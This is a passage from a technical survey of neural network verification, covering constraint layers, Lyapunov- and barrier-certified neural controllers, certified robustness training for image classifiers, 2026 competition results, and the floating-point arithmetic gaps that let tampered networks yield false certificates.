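A final layer can force the outputs to satisfy linear equations, whatever the rest of the network computes. Suppose three outputs are shares that must add up to 1, and the network produces 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4. The total is 0.3 too high, so the layer subtracts 0.1 from each and returns 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the closest point at which the equation holds. For a general set of independent equations Ay = b, the layer replaces the raw output y with

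y − Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹(Ay − b).

When the equations are the same for every input, this adds only a small matrix multiplication. Inequalities usually require more computation, because the layer may have to solve a small optimisation problem for each input. As with the layer that reorders ACAS Xu scores, the outputs are guaranteed to satisfy the constraint but may still be wrong.

Monotone parts can also make other properties faster to prove. In *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*, Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026) build a network as the difference P(x) − N(x) of two monotone networks. For x between a and b, the output must lie between P(a) − N(b) and P(b) − N(a), so running P and N at a and b is enough to bound it. In eight-layer networks on a small one-input task, this was 256 times faster than CROWN, the straight-line method from the first section.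 It was about 20,600 times faster than a version of CROWN that optimises its lines, and its range was 5.1 per cent wider. On small regression tasks, R², a measure of accuracy whose maximum is 1, was within 0.011 of that of unconstrained networks.

The drawback is looser bounds for functions that both rise and fall. Fingerhut and colleagues prove that the computed range is at least as wide as the total amount by which the output rises and falls. On [−1, 1], the absolute value falls by 1 and then rises by 1, so the computed range is at least 2 wide, although the true range is only 1 wide. Choosing P(x) = ReLU(x) and N(x) = −ReLU(−x) gives [0, 2], the same range that interval arithmetic gave. No other choice of P and N brings the upper limit below 2, so training cannot make this architecture prove in one step that the output is at most 1.5. The verifier still has to split the input range at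 zero.

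## Controllers trained together with a stability proof

In a closed loop, a network's outputs change its later inputs. The ACAS Xu proofs left this loop out, and it isn't covered by proving properties of single outputs, such as that a score is monotone or that a forbidden advisory is never given. Control engineers handle such loops with a method from the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, who showed in 1892 how to prove that a system settles down without having to solve its equations of motion. Researchers now train a neural controller together with a proof of this kind.

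### A quantity that falls at every step

Let x be the state of the system (for a pendulum, its angle and speed of rotation), x⁺ the state one time step later, and x* the goal, a state in which the controlled system stays put. A Lyapunov function V gives every state a number that acts as a distance from the goal. This need not be ordinary distance. For example, a weak motor may have to swing a pendulum away from upright to gain speed, and V must fall even during that swing.

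Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, use these conditions on a box B of states:

V(x*) = 0, and V(x) > 0 for every other x;
if V(x) < ρ, then V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x), and x⁺ is still in B.

The number κ is the fraction by which V must fall at each step, and the verified region consists of the states in B where V is below ρ. The second condition concerns only one step, but it covers all future steps. After a step from inside the region, V is lower and the state is still in B, so the new state is also inside the region and the condition applies again. After t steps, V is at most (1 − κ)ᵗ times its starting value. With κ = 0.1, it falls below 1 per cent of that value within 44 steps. The verifier therefore checks one property for every state in a box, without having to follow trajectories. This is the standard verification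 problem, with the controller, the dynamics and V joined into a single function.

A simple example shows why the proofs cover a region and not every state. A state x grows by half at each step unless a motor pushes back: x⁺ = 1.5x + u, where the push u must lie in [−1, 1]. The controller applies u = −x, clipped to that range, and the proof uses V(x) = |x|. For |x| up to 1, the next state is 0.5x, so V halves. For larger |x|, the next value of V is 1.5|x| − 1, which is smaller than |x| only if |x| is below 2. At |x| = 2 the state stops shrinking, and beyond 2 it grows without bound whatever push is applied. If V must fall by at least a tenth at each step, the verified region shrinks to |x| below about 1.67.

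### Barrier certificates

Sometimes a system only has to avoid unsafe states, not reach a goal. A barrier certificate is a function h that is at most 0 on every permitted starting state and above 0 on every unsafe state. It must also satisfy h(x⁺) ≤ 0 whenever h(x) ≤ 0. A system that starts in a permitted state can then never reach an unsafe one.

In the example, h(x) = |x| − 2 proves that a state starting within [−2, 2] never leaves that interval. No Lyapunov function could cover the whole interval, because a state starting at x = 2 stays there and never reaches the goal. A Lyapunov proof also serves as a barrier if every unsafe state lies outside the verified region. The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) treats both kinds of condition as inequalities that a network verifier can check over a region of states.

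### Training the controller and V together

Training usually starts from a rough controller, often a classical linear one. The program samples states from the box, uses the model of the dynamics to compute the next state for each, and measures how badly the second condition fails. It then moves each sample in small steps toward states where the failure is worse. The program adds the worst states to the training set and adjusts both networks to remove the violations, which can change the controller's actions, the shape of V, or both. When the search stops finding violations, a verifier checks the whole region, and any counterexample it finds goes back into training.

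The training loss has to reward a large region where V is below ρ, because a V that exceeds ρ almost everywhere would satisfy the second condition trivially. The first condition can hold by construction. Shi and colleagues write V as |φ(x) − φ(x*)|, where φ is an ordinary network, plus a term that grows with distance from the goal. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) guarantees the first condition with other architectures, including input-convex networks, and its method can enlarge the verified region afterwards without retraining.

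Any function that passes the check is a valid certificate, however it was found, so nobody has to trust the training that produced V. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) calls such certificates neural proofs.

The loop is fragile, though. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) tested it on a cart that balances a pole in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*. Training on counterexamples from the start failed every time. They had more success when they first added a stage that samples states both inside and outside the current estimate of the region, and widens the training box as simulated trajectories move further out. Random sampling was ineffective here because the final region filled less than 1 per cent of the box.

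After that first stage alone, every simulated trajectory converged, so the controllers would have passed testing, but a search still found violations in every run. Only the two stages together gave controllers that passed formal verification. The first-stage controllers may still have worked, since a violation can mean only that V has the wrong shape.

### Certified training with branch and bound

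Training on counterexamples removes the violations that a search can find, but it does not tighten the bounds that the verifier later computes. Shi and colleagues therefore use certified training. Their method, CT-BaB, divides the box B into smaller boxes, much as abstraction-guided training does for the ACAS Xu rules, and trains the networks to reduce a straight-line bound on the violation in each box to zero.

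At first most boxes are too large for useful bounds. After each pass through the data, CT-BaB cuts every unproved box in half along the state variable whose split gives the lowest loss, so the boxes become small only where the problem is hard. For a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) that moves in a vertical plane, training began with 46,336 boxes and ended with 29 million, of which 95.6 per cent were already proved. The verifier α,β-CROWN then loaded these boxes and kept splitting until it had proved the rest.

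Shi and colleagues compare the results with the best earlier method, which trained on counterexamples, except for the cart, where they had only an older method, and the aircraft, where they had none. The volumes are in each system's own units, so they can be compared only within a row.

| System | State variables | Earlier volume | Earlier verification time | CT-BaB volume | CT-BaB verification time |
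|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 239 | 33 s | 505 | 1.8 s |
| Vehicle following a path, tight steering limit | 2 | 10.5 | 34 s | 14.0 | 3.6 s |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 0.037 | 2.2 min | 1.35 | 2.7 s |
| Vertical take-off aircraft | 6 | – | – | 47.0 | 16 s |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 3.29 | 1.1 h | 54.4 | 49 s |
| Planar quadrotor, lidar only | 8 | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 8.9 h | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.8 h |

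In the last system, the controller doesn't receive the drone's height and tilt directly. A second network estimates them, and their rates of change, from four laser distance readings. The errors in these four estimates also count as state variables, for a total of eight.

The gains are real, but comparing volumes makes them look larger than they are. In eight dimensions, a region with 164 times the volume is only about 1.9 times as wide in each direction. The region also fills only about 0.1 per cent of the box the researchers chose, compared with 88 per cent for the pendulum.

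Training also takes longer, which reduces the overall time saved. For the six-variable quadrotor, training took 1.5 hours instead of 8 minutes, and the total time rose from 1.2 hours to 1.5. On the lidar version, the total fell from 9 hours to 2.8. The saved boxes were essential there, because the verifier ran out of time after 12 hours when it started from scratch on the same networks.

These networks are very small. The controllers have eight neurons in each hidden layer, and for the systems with four or more state variables, V is a quadratic function with trained coefficients rather than a neural network.

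### The control benchmarks of 2026

The 2026 verification competition included two sets of control problems. One adapts CT-BaB's planar quadrotor to suit general verifiers by replacing the equations of motion with a small ReLU network trained to imitate the physics. The combined network has 275 weights and six inputs. Each of the 80 checks covers the states where V lies between two limits. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck decided all 80, with 68 properties holding and 12 failing. No other verifier proved any of the 68, although two found some of the counterexamples. The number of weights is a poor guide to difficulty, since tools that proved none of the 68 can handle image classifiers thousands of times larger.

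The other set, called cersyve, has nine control tasks with two to six state variables. Each network combines a safety certificate with the dynamics, the controller and the constraints. The verifier has to prove two properties over the whole bounded state space: the certificate marks as safe only states that satisfy the constraints, and the system never leaves the marked states. The benchmark includes two certificates for each task, one from before fine-tuning and one from after. The competition used 12 networks. Three verifiers decided all of them, finding that six meet both properties and six don't. The simple baseline found all six counterexamples but completed no proofs.

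### Why each extra state variable costs so much

Each state variable multiplies the number of boxes, as each input did for ACAS Xu. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) proves a worst-case limit on the number of boxes its branch-and-bound method uses. If the verifier needs bounds twice as precise, this limit rises by a factor of 2ⁿ for n state variables. This factor is 4 for a pendulum (2 state variables), 64 for a planar quadrotor (6) and 4,096 for a quadrotor that moves in three dimensions (12).

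CT-BaB's final verification follows the same pattern. It went through 12 boxes for the pendulum with the strong motor, about 18,000 for the cart, 154 million for the planar quadrotor and 2.7 billion for the lidar version. The controllers were all about the same size.

Better bounds delay the growth. Wei and colleagues use networks with a fixed limit on sensitivity, which also lets them bound how sharply the output can curve. The error of a bound that uses the slope at the centre of a box shrinks with the square of the box's width, so halving the width cuts the error to a quarter instead of a half.

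CT-BaB treats time as a series of short steps. When time is continuous instead, the condition multiplies the slope of V by the speed at which the state changes, and straight-line bounds handle products badly. Li and colleagues extended α,β-CROWN to these products. The extended version verified systems with two state variables in about 4 seconds, while the older solver dReal took between two minutes and 11 hours. Verifying the cart still took 21 hours, although the verified region was 330 times the size of the best earlier one.

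For the planar quadrotor, Li and colleagues proved the condition only in a very thin shell of states around a smaller region. The proof took 58 hours. It shows that the drone can't leave that region, but not that it reaches its hovering point.

They also trained a controller for the quadrotor with 12 state variables. More than a million simulated trajectories all converged, so the failure rate for randomly drawn starts is at most about three in a million, with 95 per cent confidence. But a longer search often still found states that violated the Lyapunov condition, so the controller's stability is not proved.

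The exact record as of late 2026 is unclear. *Learning Regions of Attraction for Transverse Feedback Linearization under Controller Singularities* (2026) reports that neural Lyapunov functions have been exactly verified for systems with six to twelve state variables. However, Li and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no earlier method had estimated any region of attraction for their 12-variable quadrotor. Both may be right if the larger proofs concern other systems or simpler models. The lidar quadrotor's eight variables are the safer figure to quote.

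Systems made of many similar parts can avoid the limit. In a line of vehicles, each vehicle can have its own V, with a condition that limits how strongly its neighbours disturb it. *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025) proves that parts with the same structure can share a certificate, so a verifier needs to check only a small representative network. *Neural Vector Lyapunov-Razumikhin Certificates for Delayed Interconnected Systems* (2026) extends this to systems with delays. This approach doesn't help with a single machine whose state variables all affect one another.

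### When the dynamics are random

Wind and sensor noise can push V up even when the controller is good. The usual remedy is to require only that the expected next value of V never exceed its current value, which makes V a supermartingale. If V is also never negative and is at least 1 on every unsafe state, the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most the value of V at the start.

To see why, suppose each run stops when it first becomes unsafe. The average of V over all runs cannot rise above its starting value. If a fraction p of the runs have stopped, V is at least 1 in each of them, so the average is at least p. Therefore p is at most the starting value of V.

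For example, let V halve with probability 0.9 and double with probability 0.1 at each step. Its expected next value is 0.45 + 0.2 = 0.65 of its current value. From V = 0.02, the proof limits the chance of ever reaching V = 1 to 2 per cent. This certificate is valid but very loose, because the true chance is about two in a million. Raising V to the power 3.17 gives another supermartingale, which lowers the limit to about four in a million. Training a neural V is a search for a better certificate of this kind. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) draws on several years of work that carries out this search with a learner and a verifier.

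This guarantee is stronger than one from random testing because the probability is only over the noise, and the limit holds for every starting state in the region, including one an adversary picks. But the verifier must bound an average over all possible disturbances, and the designer must know how those disturbances are distributed.

### A guarantee about the model

A robustness proof for an image classifier shows that one answer stays the same under small changes to one input. A Lyapunov proof covers any number of decisions, from any start in the region, and shows where the machine will end up, which is much closer to what people want to know about a controller. But the robustness proof requires no knowledge of the world outside the network, whereas the Lyapunov proof relies on equations that describe the machine and applies to the real machine only as far as they are accurate.

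In the one-variable example, suppose the state really grows by a factor of 1.6 at each step instead of 1.5. The margin κ = 0.1 is large enough to cover the error, and every state in the verified region still converges. If the factor is 1.7, a state that starts at 1.6 moves to 1.72, then 1.92, then 2.27, and never comes back, even though 1.6 is in the verified region.

Wei and colleagues build such errors into the condition by requiring V to decrease even under the worst disturbance within a stated limit. This guarantees that the system ends up near the goal, but not exactly at it. They describe this guarantee as "exactly as strong as the model-error bound itself", and leave finding that bound to others. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) starts from measurements instead of known equations. dReal confirmed its Lyapunov conditions for a system with three state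 variables, an iron ball held up by a magnet.

The lidar quadrotor model assumes that laser readings are exact distances to a perfectly flat floor and that physics advances in steps of a hundredth of a second. The competition's version adds another assumption, because its proofs are about a network that only approximates the quadrotor's motion.

Researchers can also make mistakes when writing the problem down. Li and colleagues found that two earlier continuous-time methods had mishandled the control input at the goal, so the goal was not a resting state and the convergence guarantees were unsound. Shi and colleagues mention that training stopped working for a published controller for the vertical take-off aircraft once other researchers had fixed an error in the code.

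*Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) studies certificates in systems that are already running, where a monitor could in principle detect that the real disturbances don't match the assumed ones. For a drone near its hovering point, there are at least good physical equations to start from. For a general AI system, researchers would first have to build a world model, which is the aim of the proposals for Guaranteed Safe AI.

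## Image classifiers trained for provable robustness

Image classifiers have neither the physically meaningful inputs of ACAS Xu nor the equations of motion behind a Lyapunov proof. Researchers therefore usually prove only robustness, meaning that the classifier gives a known photograph the same label after any small enough change to its pixels. This rules out adversarial examples near that photograph, which are altered copies that look the same to people but that the classifier gets wrong.

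Most experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 photographs in ten classes, such as aeroplanes and frogs. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, giving 3,072 values that run from 0 to 255. A radius of ε = 2/255 lets every value rise or fall by up to 2 at the same time. Each value then has up to five whole-number settings, so a single certificate can cover as many as 10²¹⁴⁷ images.

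### Training on interval bounds

Interval bound propagation gives each neuron a centre and a radius. If c and r are the centres and radii of a linear layer's inputs, and the layer has weights W and biases b, its outputs have

centre Wc + b and radius |W|r,

where |W| is W with the minus signs removed. Take a neuron that computes x₁ − 2x₂, with inputs of 0.6 and 0.2 that can each be off by 0.1. Its centre is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and its radius is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. The minus sign drops out of the radius because the two errors can always point in the directions that add up. A ReLU then turns the range [−0.1, 0.5] into [0, 0.5], which has centre 0.25 and radius 0.25, and the next layer starts from there. Bounding a layer takes two matrix multiplications instead of one, which is cheap enough to do for every training image.

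At the output, the program compares the lowest possible score of the correct class with the highest possible score of every other class. Suppose the original photograph scores 3.0 for "cat", the correct class, and 2.5 for "dog", and the bounds allow these scores to change by up to 0.4 and 0.3 respectively. "Cat" leads by 0.5 on the original photograph, but in the worst case the bounds allow, "dog" leads by 0.2 (2.8 against 2.6). The usual training loss for two classes is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the lead of the correct class. This loss is 0.47 for the original photograph and 0.80 for the worst case. Certified training adjusts the weights to lower the worst-case loss. Once that loss falls below log 2, about 0.69, the correct class leads even in the worst case, so the photograph is certified.

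In an untrained network the ranges can explode from layer to layer, so training at the full radius from the start is unstable. Researchers therefore train on unaltered images for at most a few passes through the data, then raise the radius from zero. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* describes a schedule in which the radius grows exponentially for the first quarter of this ramp and linearly after that. The whole training run takes 160 passes for a final radius of 2/255 and 260 for 8/255. Early versions needed hundreds of passes for the ramp alone. Researchers later shortened the ramp by using smaller starting weights and normalising the values before each ReLU.

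### Why loose bounds train better

Tighter bounds overestimate the worst case less, but training with them usually produces worse networks. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) cite two explanations for this in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*.

One problem with tighter bounds is that they make the loss jump. CROWN, for example, places a straight line below every ReLU that might be on or off. A common rule chooses a flat line if most of the neuron's range is negative and a line of slope 1 if most of it is positive. A tiny change to a weight can switch the choice and shift the bound abruptly, which disrupts gradient-based training. Interval bounds avoid these jumps because they change continuously with the weights.

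The other explanation is that training on intervals moves the weights towards forms for which intervals are tight. How tight they are depends on the network. They are exact for 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂), where each input appears only once, but not for the absolute-value network in the first section, where x appears twice.

Looser bounds do not always give better results. CROWN-IBP uses intervals for the inner layers and straight-line bounds for the output. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025) retrained the main methods under equal conditions for their benchmark, *CTBENCH*. CROWN-IBP certified 57.11 per cent of CIFAR-10 test images at radius 2/255, against 55.99 per cent for plain intervals, but at 8/255 it certified 32.59 per cent, against 35.28. So the advantage of loose bounds is clearest at large radii.

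### Mixing proofs with attacks

Interval training makes proofs easy but greatly reduces accuracy. Adversarial training keeps accuracy higher but produces networks that are hard to verify. An attack program alters each training image in small steps that raise the loss, staying within the allowed radius, and the network trains on the altered image. At a radius of 2/255, an adversarially trained network in Mao and colleagues' benchmark classified 88.67 per cent of clean images correctly and withstood a strong set of attacks on 72.41 per cent. But the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each.

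The two training losses lie on either side of the true one:

loss on the attacked image ≤ worst-case loss ≤ loss from interval bounds.

The best current methods aim somewhere in between. SABR computes interval bounds over a small box near the attacked image instead of over the full set of allowed changes:

L_SABR = interval loss over a box of radius τε, with τ between 0 and 1.

The box must stay inside the allowed set. If ε is 2 colour steps, τ is 0.1 and the attack raised a colour value by the full 2 steps, the box covers increases of 1.6 to 2 steps in that value. With a smaller box, less slack builds up from layer to layer.

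MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the two losses:

L_MTL-IBP = (1 − α)·L_attack + α·L_interval.

The weight α can be very small. Melis and colleagues, who use the same kind of average, tried values from 0.0005 to 0.05. As they lowered α, clean accuracy rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then fell sharply once the network became too hard to verify.

Neither formula gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so these methods are "certified training" only in a loose sense. A low loss does not prove that the network is robust, and every guarantee comes from the verifier that checks the finished network.

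The newest methods add a teacher, an adversarially trained network that the new network learns to imitate. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) trained the new network to match the teacher's internal features. Over six training runs at 2/255, average clean accuracy rose from 79.83 to 81.59 per cent and average certified accuracy from 63.51 to 64.43 per cent, with no overlap between the 95 per cent confidence intervals. Melis and colleagues matched the teacher's output probabilities instead and reached 79.21 per cent clean and 65.08 per cent certified accuracy. In a direct comparison, they report certifying up to 5.4 points more than De Palma's method, but this probably overstates the advantage, because their version of that method certified only 59.80 per cent, well below De Palma's own result.

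### What the best networks achieve

For the 2026 verification competition, Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six networks with recent methods. Ladner and colleagues report the results of checking each network on 10,000 test images with α,β-CROWN. TinyImageNet has 64 × 64 pixels per image and 200 classes.

| Images and radius | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided after 1,000 s |
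|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Seven layers | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Seven wide layers | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Seven layers | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Seven wide layers | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Seven layers | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Seven wide layers | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

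Mao and colleagues report that, with ordinary training, the same seven-layer design correctly classifies 91.27 per cent of CIFAR-10 images and 47.96 per cent of TinyImageNet images. Training for provable robustness at 2/255 therefore lowers CIFAR-10 accuracy by about 8 points, and two-thirds of the test images get a certificate. At 8/255 it lowers accuracy by 34 points, and the resulting classifier gets more than four in ten unaltered photographs wrong, which would rule it out for almost any practical use.

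Training for robustness accounts for only part of that loss. At 8/255, the better of Mao and colleagues' two adversarially trained networks kept 78.95 per cent clean accuracy and withstood attacks on 42.48 per cent of images. Training for robustness therefore lowered clean accuracy by about 12 points, and making the robustness provable lowered it by about 22 more. Much larger networks trained on far more data withstand attacks on more images. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) gives the CIFAR-10 record as 74 per cent, reached after training on 300 million generated images, but that robustness is not proved for any image.

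Clean and certified accuracy are both lower on harder images. On ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels, De Palma's method reached 28.62 per cent clean accuracy and 14.12 per cent certified accuracy at a radius of only 1/255.

### Comparing whole trade-offs

A single pair of clean and certified accuracies is a poor basis for ranking methods, because every method has settings that trade one for the other, and a researcher can pick the settings that make a new method look good. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos therefore compared the full range of trade-offs each method can reach.

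They tested plain intervals, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP. For each method and benchmark, a search program tried 300 combinations of settings, including the learning rate, the length of the ramp, the training radius and the mix of losses. Fully verifying every trial would have taken too much computation, so the search scored networks with fast bounds, and α,β-CROWN checked only a selection of the best. This shortcut worked almost perfectly at 8/255. But for MTL-IBP at 2/255, the fast and complete scores ranked the final networks quite differently (a correlation of 0.33), so the search may have missed better settings.

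The search beat most published results. On TinyImageNet it raised MTL-IBP's clean accuracy from 35.97 to 39.75 per cent and its certified accuracy from 27.73 to 30.67 per cent. The latter figure is also higher than the 28.19 per cent that Melis and colleagues present as the state of the art.

Older methods also improved. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CROWN-IBP, from 2020, rose from 71.52 to 76.78 per cent clean accuracy and from 53.97 to 59.86 per cent certified accuracy. At 8/255, a network trained with plain intervals reached 35.35 per cent certified accuracy, slightly more than the 35.27 per cent of a comparable MTL-IBP network, but its clean accuracy was about 3 points lower. Mao and colleagues had already found that recent methods lose much of their claimed advantage when older ones are tuned as carefully. They also found errors in how published code normalised each layer's values.

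Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos conclude that progress at large radii has stalled. The certified accuracy results strongly support this. At 8/255, plain intervals reached 34.97 per cent in 2021 and the competition network reaches 35.49 per cent, a difference about as large as the variation between training runs of the same method. Clean accuracy improved from 48.94 to 57.19 per cent, but tuning alone takes plain intervals to 52.59 per cent with about the same certified accuracy, so newer methods account for only part of that gain.

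The study also exposes a common bad habit among researchers in this field, who choose their settings using the same test images that they use for the final score. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos did so too, to keep their results comparable. They then repeated the CIFAR-10 searches with a fifth of the training images set aside for choosing settings. At 2/255 every method's trade-offs got worse, and at 8/255 nearly all did. They infer that published scores substantially overstate how well these networks handle new images. Setting images aside can leave fewer for training, which may explain part of the drop, but the direction is clear enough to treat all the accuracies above as somewhat optimistic.

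### The cost of proof

Kaulen's six competition networks required 60,000 checks. Of these, 2,994 reached the 1,000-second limit without an answer, taking about 830 hours of computing in total. The two CIFAR-10 networks for the smaller radius account for 2,091 of the timeouts.

The smaller radius is harder to verify because at 2/255 there are many images that fast bounds cannot prove robust and attacks cannot break. For a published MTL-IBP network at 2/255, fast bounds alone certified 51.35 per cent of images, and branch and bound raised this to 63.24 per cent. At 8/255 the corresponding figures were 34.64 and 35.44 per cent.

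If verification times out on an image, the image counts as uncertified even if the network is robust there. The true robust accuracy of the wide network at 2/255 could therefore lie between 60.28 and 74.61 per cent. It might be more robust than the narrower network that scores higher in the table, but finding out would take more computation.

In the Pareto study, complete verification of the selected MTL-IBP and SABR networks at 2/255 took 1,311 and 1,585 hours. Reducing the time limit from 1,000 seconds per image to 100 cut this to 208 and 227 hours and identified nearly the same best settings. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos therefore want researchers to aim for networks that verify quickly instead of raising time limits to gain a few more certificates. However, a ranking of training methods doesn't help someone who needs a certificate for one particular image.

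Better algorithms are slowly reducing the time that proofs take. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) improves how α,β-CROWN chooses which ReLU to split, by testing the effects of a split in advance. On six networks, proofs that needed splitting were 15 to 24 per cent faster with this method, and the total number of proofs found rose from 411 to 413.

### The 2026 competition

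Thirteen verifiers took part in the competition, on cloud computers of equal cost. They earned 10 points for a correct verdict and lost 150 for a wrong one. Ladner and colleagues rank α,β-CROWN first, the AI-written Vibecheck second, PyRAT third and NeuralSAT fourth. The best verifier on each benchmark received 100 points even if it decided few of the checks, so a high overall score doesn't mean that a verifier decided most of them.

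The networks range from the 300-neuron ACAS Xu controllers to VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights. Two benchmarks consist of residual networks of up to 21 layers that classify CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet photographs. The only transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, are two image classifiers with two or three layers and about 60 per cent clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Their designers kept them small because transformers are hard to verify.

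In another benchmark, which uses text, a language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a classifier with 128 hidden neurons decides, for example, whether the user is asking if the chatbot is a robot. The specification requires the classifier to give the same answer everywhere in a box drawn around the reworded versions of a sentence. A proof covers only the classifier, not the language model that produces the numbers.

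For several of these benchmarks, the designers removed images that fast bounds could already certify and most of those that an attack could break. The share of checks that a verifier decides on them is therefore not the network's certified accuracy.

Classifiers with tens of millions of weights can be verified when the changes to the image are small and the training suits the verifier. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) used α,β-CROWN to prove properties of image classifiers with 14.4 to 31.6 million weights. In its lookahead-branching experiments, 117 proofs on a TinyImageNet network averaged about 23 seconds each, though all of them required splitting the problem into cases.

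### Why the number of weights misleads

The clearest evidence comes from the seven-layer design. After certified training, about two-thirds of test images are proved robust to perturbations of up to 2/255, compared with almost none after adversarial training, although both networks have the same number of weights.

This design shows another problem with counting weights. The CIFAR-10 version has about 17 million weights, and 98 per cent of them are in a single layer that feeds 512 neurons. The first layer has only 1,728 weights, because it applies the same small filters across the whole image, but it feeds 65,536 neurons. Branch and bound splits neurons rather than weights, so the first layer can cause much more work than the layer with the most weights.

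The number of neurons is a better guide to how hard a network is to verify, but only neurons that can switch on or off within the allowed inputs matter. The competition benchmark Relusplitter shows this by rewriting a network so that more of its ReLUs can switch. The new network computes the same function but is harder to verify.

The set of inputs that a specification covers matters just as much. The VGG-16 specifications range from allowing changes to one pixel to allowing changes to all 150,528 colour values. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) introduced shallow networks constructed to meet their specifications. α,β-CROWN certified many of them but began to time out as the number of inputs rose or the networks came closer to violating their specifications.

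Even memory use depends on more than the number of weights. Vorobyov and Ilyushin were able to compute CROWN bounds on one graphics processor for a network with about a billion weights because the network had only one hidden layer. When they ran branch and bound, the adjustable slopes that the verifier stores for each neuron took up most of the memory.

### How far interval bounds can go

Interval bounds lose precision with depth, even in networks without ReLUs. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give the example of a layer that replaces two inputs with their sum and their difference. Applying it twice doubles each input, but the interval bounds grow fourfold because they don't account for the sum and difference depending on the same inputs. Ten such layers multiply the true range by 32 and the interval range by 1,024.

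Training can choose weights that avoid this, but not always, as Mirman, Baader and Vechev proved with a theorem about three points on a line. In practice, the final proof need not use intervals. SABR and MTL-IBP train networks for which intervals are only fairly tight, and branch and bound then supplies the tighter bounds the proof needs. This works well at 2/255, as the rise from 51 to 63 per cent shows.

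The reply is much weaker at 8/255. Fast bounds settle nearly every image that branch and bound can settle, so the best networks seem to be those that suit simple bounds, and these networks lose a third of their accuracy. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limits at this radius. The main evidence is SortNet, which has a built-in limit on sensitivity and certifies 40.39 per cent of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255. That is 5 points more than the best ReLU network, even though SortNet was published several years earlier. However, the gap could also exist because current training fails to find suitable ReLU networks.

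### When the computer rounds

All these certificates apply to a network that computes with exact real numbers. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) argue that this is the wrong network to verify, because the network people run is a different mathematical object.

The sum 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 1 in exact arithmetic but 0 in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, because the computer cannot store 2²⁴ + 1 and rounds it to 2²⁴. Changing the order to 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1. Hardware that runs many operations in parallel may add a long sum in a different order each time, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on the same input.

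An attacker can use such a sum as a hidden switch for a network's behaviour. Szász and colleagues built networks that behave well in exact arithmetic but misbehave under a particular precision or order of operations, and these networks fooled every verifier they tested. Running the verifier with more digits doesn't help, because it still analyses the network as if its arithmetic were exact. Interval arithmetic with careful rounding can cover the real computation, but only if the verifier accounts for the orders of addition that produce the extreme results.

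Rounding errors should rarely invalidate a certificate, because they are tiny and most certificates have some margin. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested this on three normally trained image classifiers and found wrong certificates only for radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, which are far too small to matter. At the radii that people care about, a search through ordinary images around the certified test images found no errors.

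The results changed when Murray tampered with the weights. In a digit classifier, Murray added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracted the effect again at the output. The two steps almost cancel in exact arithmetic, and test accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 per cent. But the large numbers magnified the rounding errors about a millionfold. The certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images, and for 24 of them Murray found an image within the radius that the network classified differently. Similar tampering with a CIFAR-10 network produced at least 370 false certificates, or 7.9 per cent. The reply therefore holds for networks from a trusted source, but not for weights that someone else may have prepared.

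Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic, in which the rounding error has a known limit, as one way to close the gap. Murray keeps floating-point numbers and calculates how far rounding can move the outputs for any input within the radius. A photograph then gets a certificate only if the correct class leads by enough to cover both the change in the input and the rounding. This stricter test removes few certificates except on CIFAR-10, where extra measurements before deployment recover most of those lost. A proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs, has verified the theory but not the Python program that issues the certificates.

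The competition adopted a compromise in 2026. A counterexample must meet the input specification exactly, and it counts against a rival's proof only if it also breaks the property when the organisers run the network in one fixed software environment. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases could give a different result on another machine.

Murray's method works on fully connected networks and measures changes by straight-line distance, so it doesn't repair the certificates in the table above. It computes, once for the whole network, a limit on how quickly the scores can change, so checking each image takes only milliseconds and requires no splitting.

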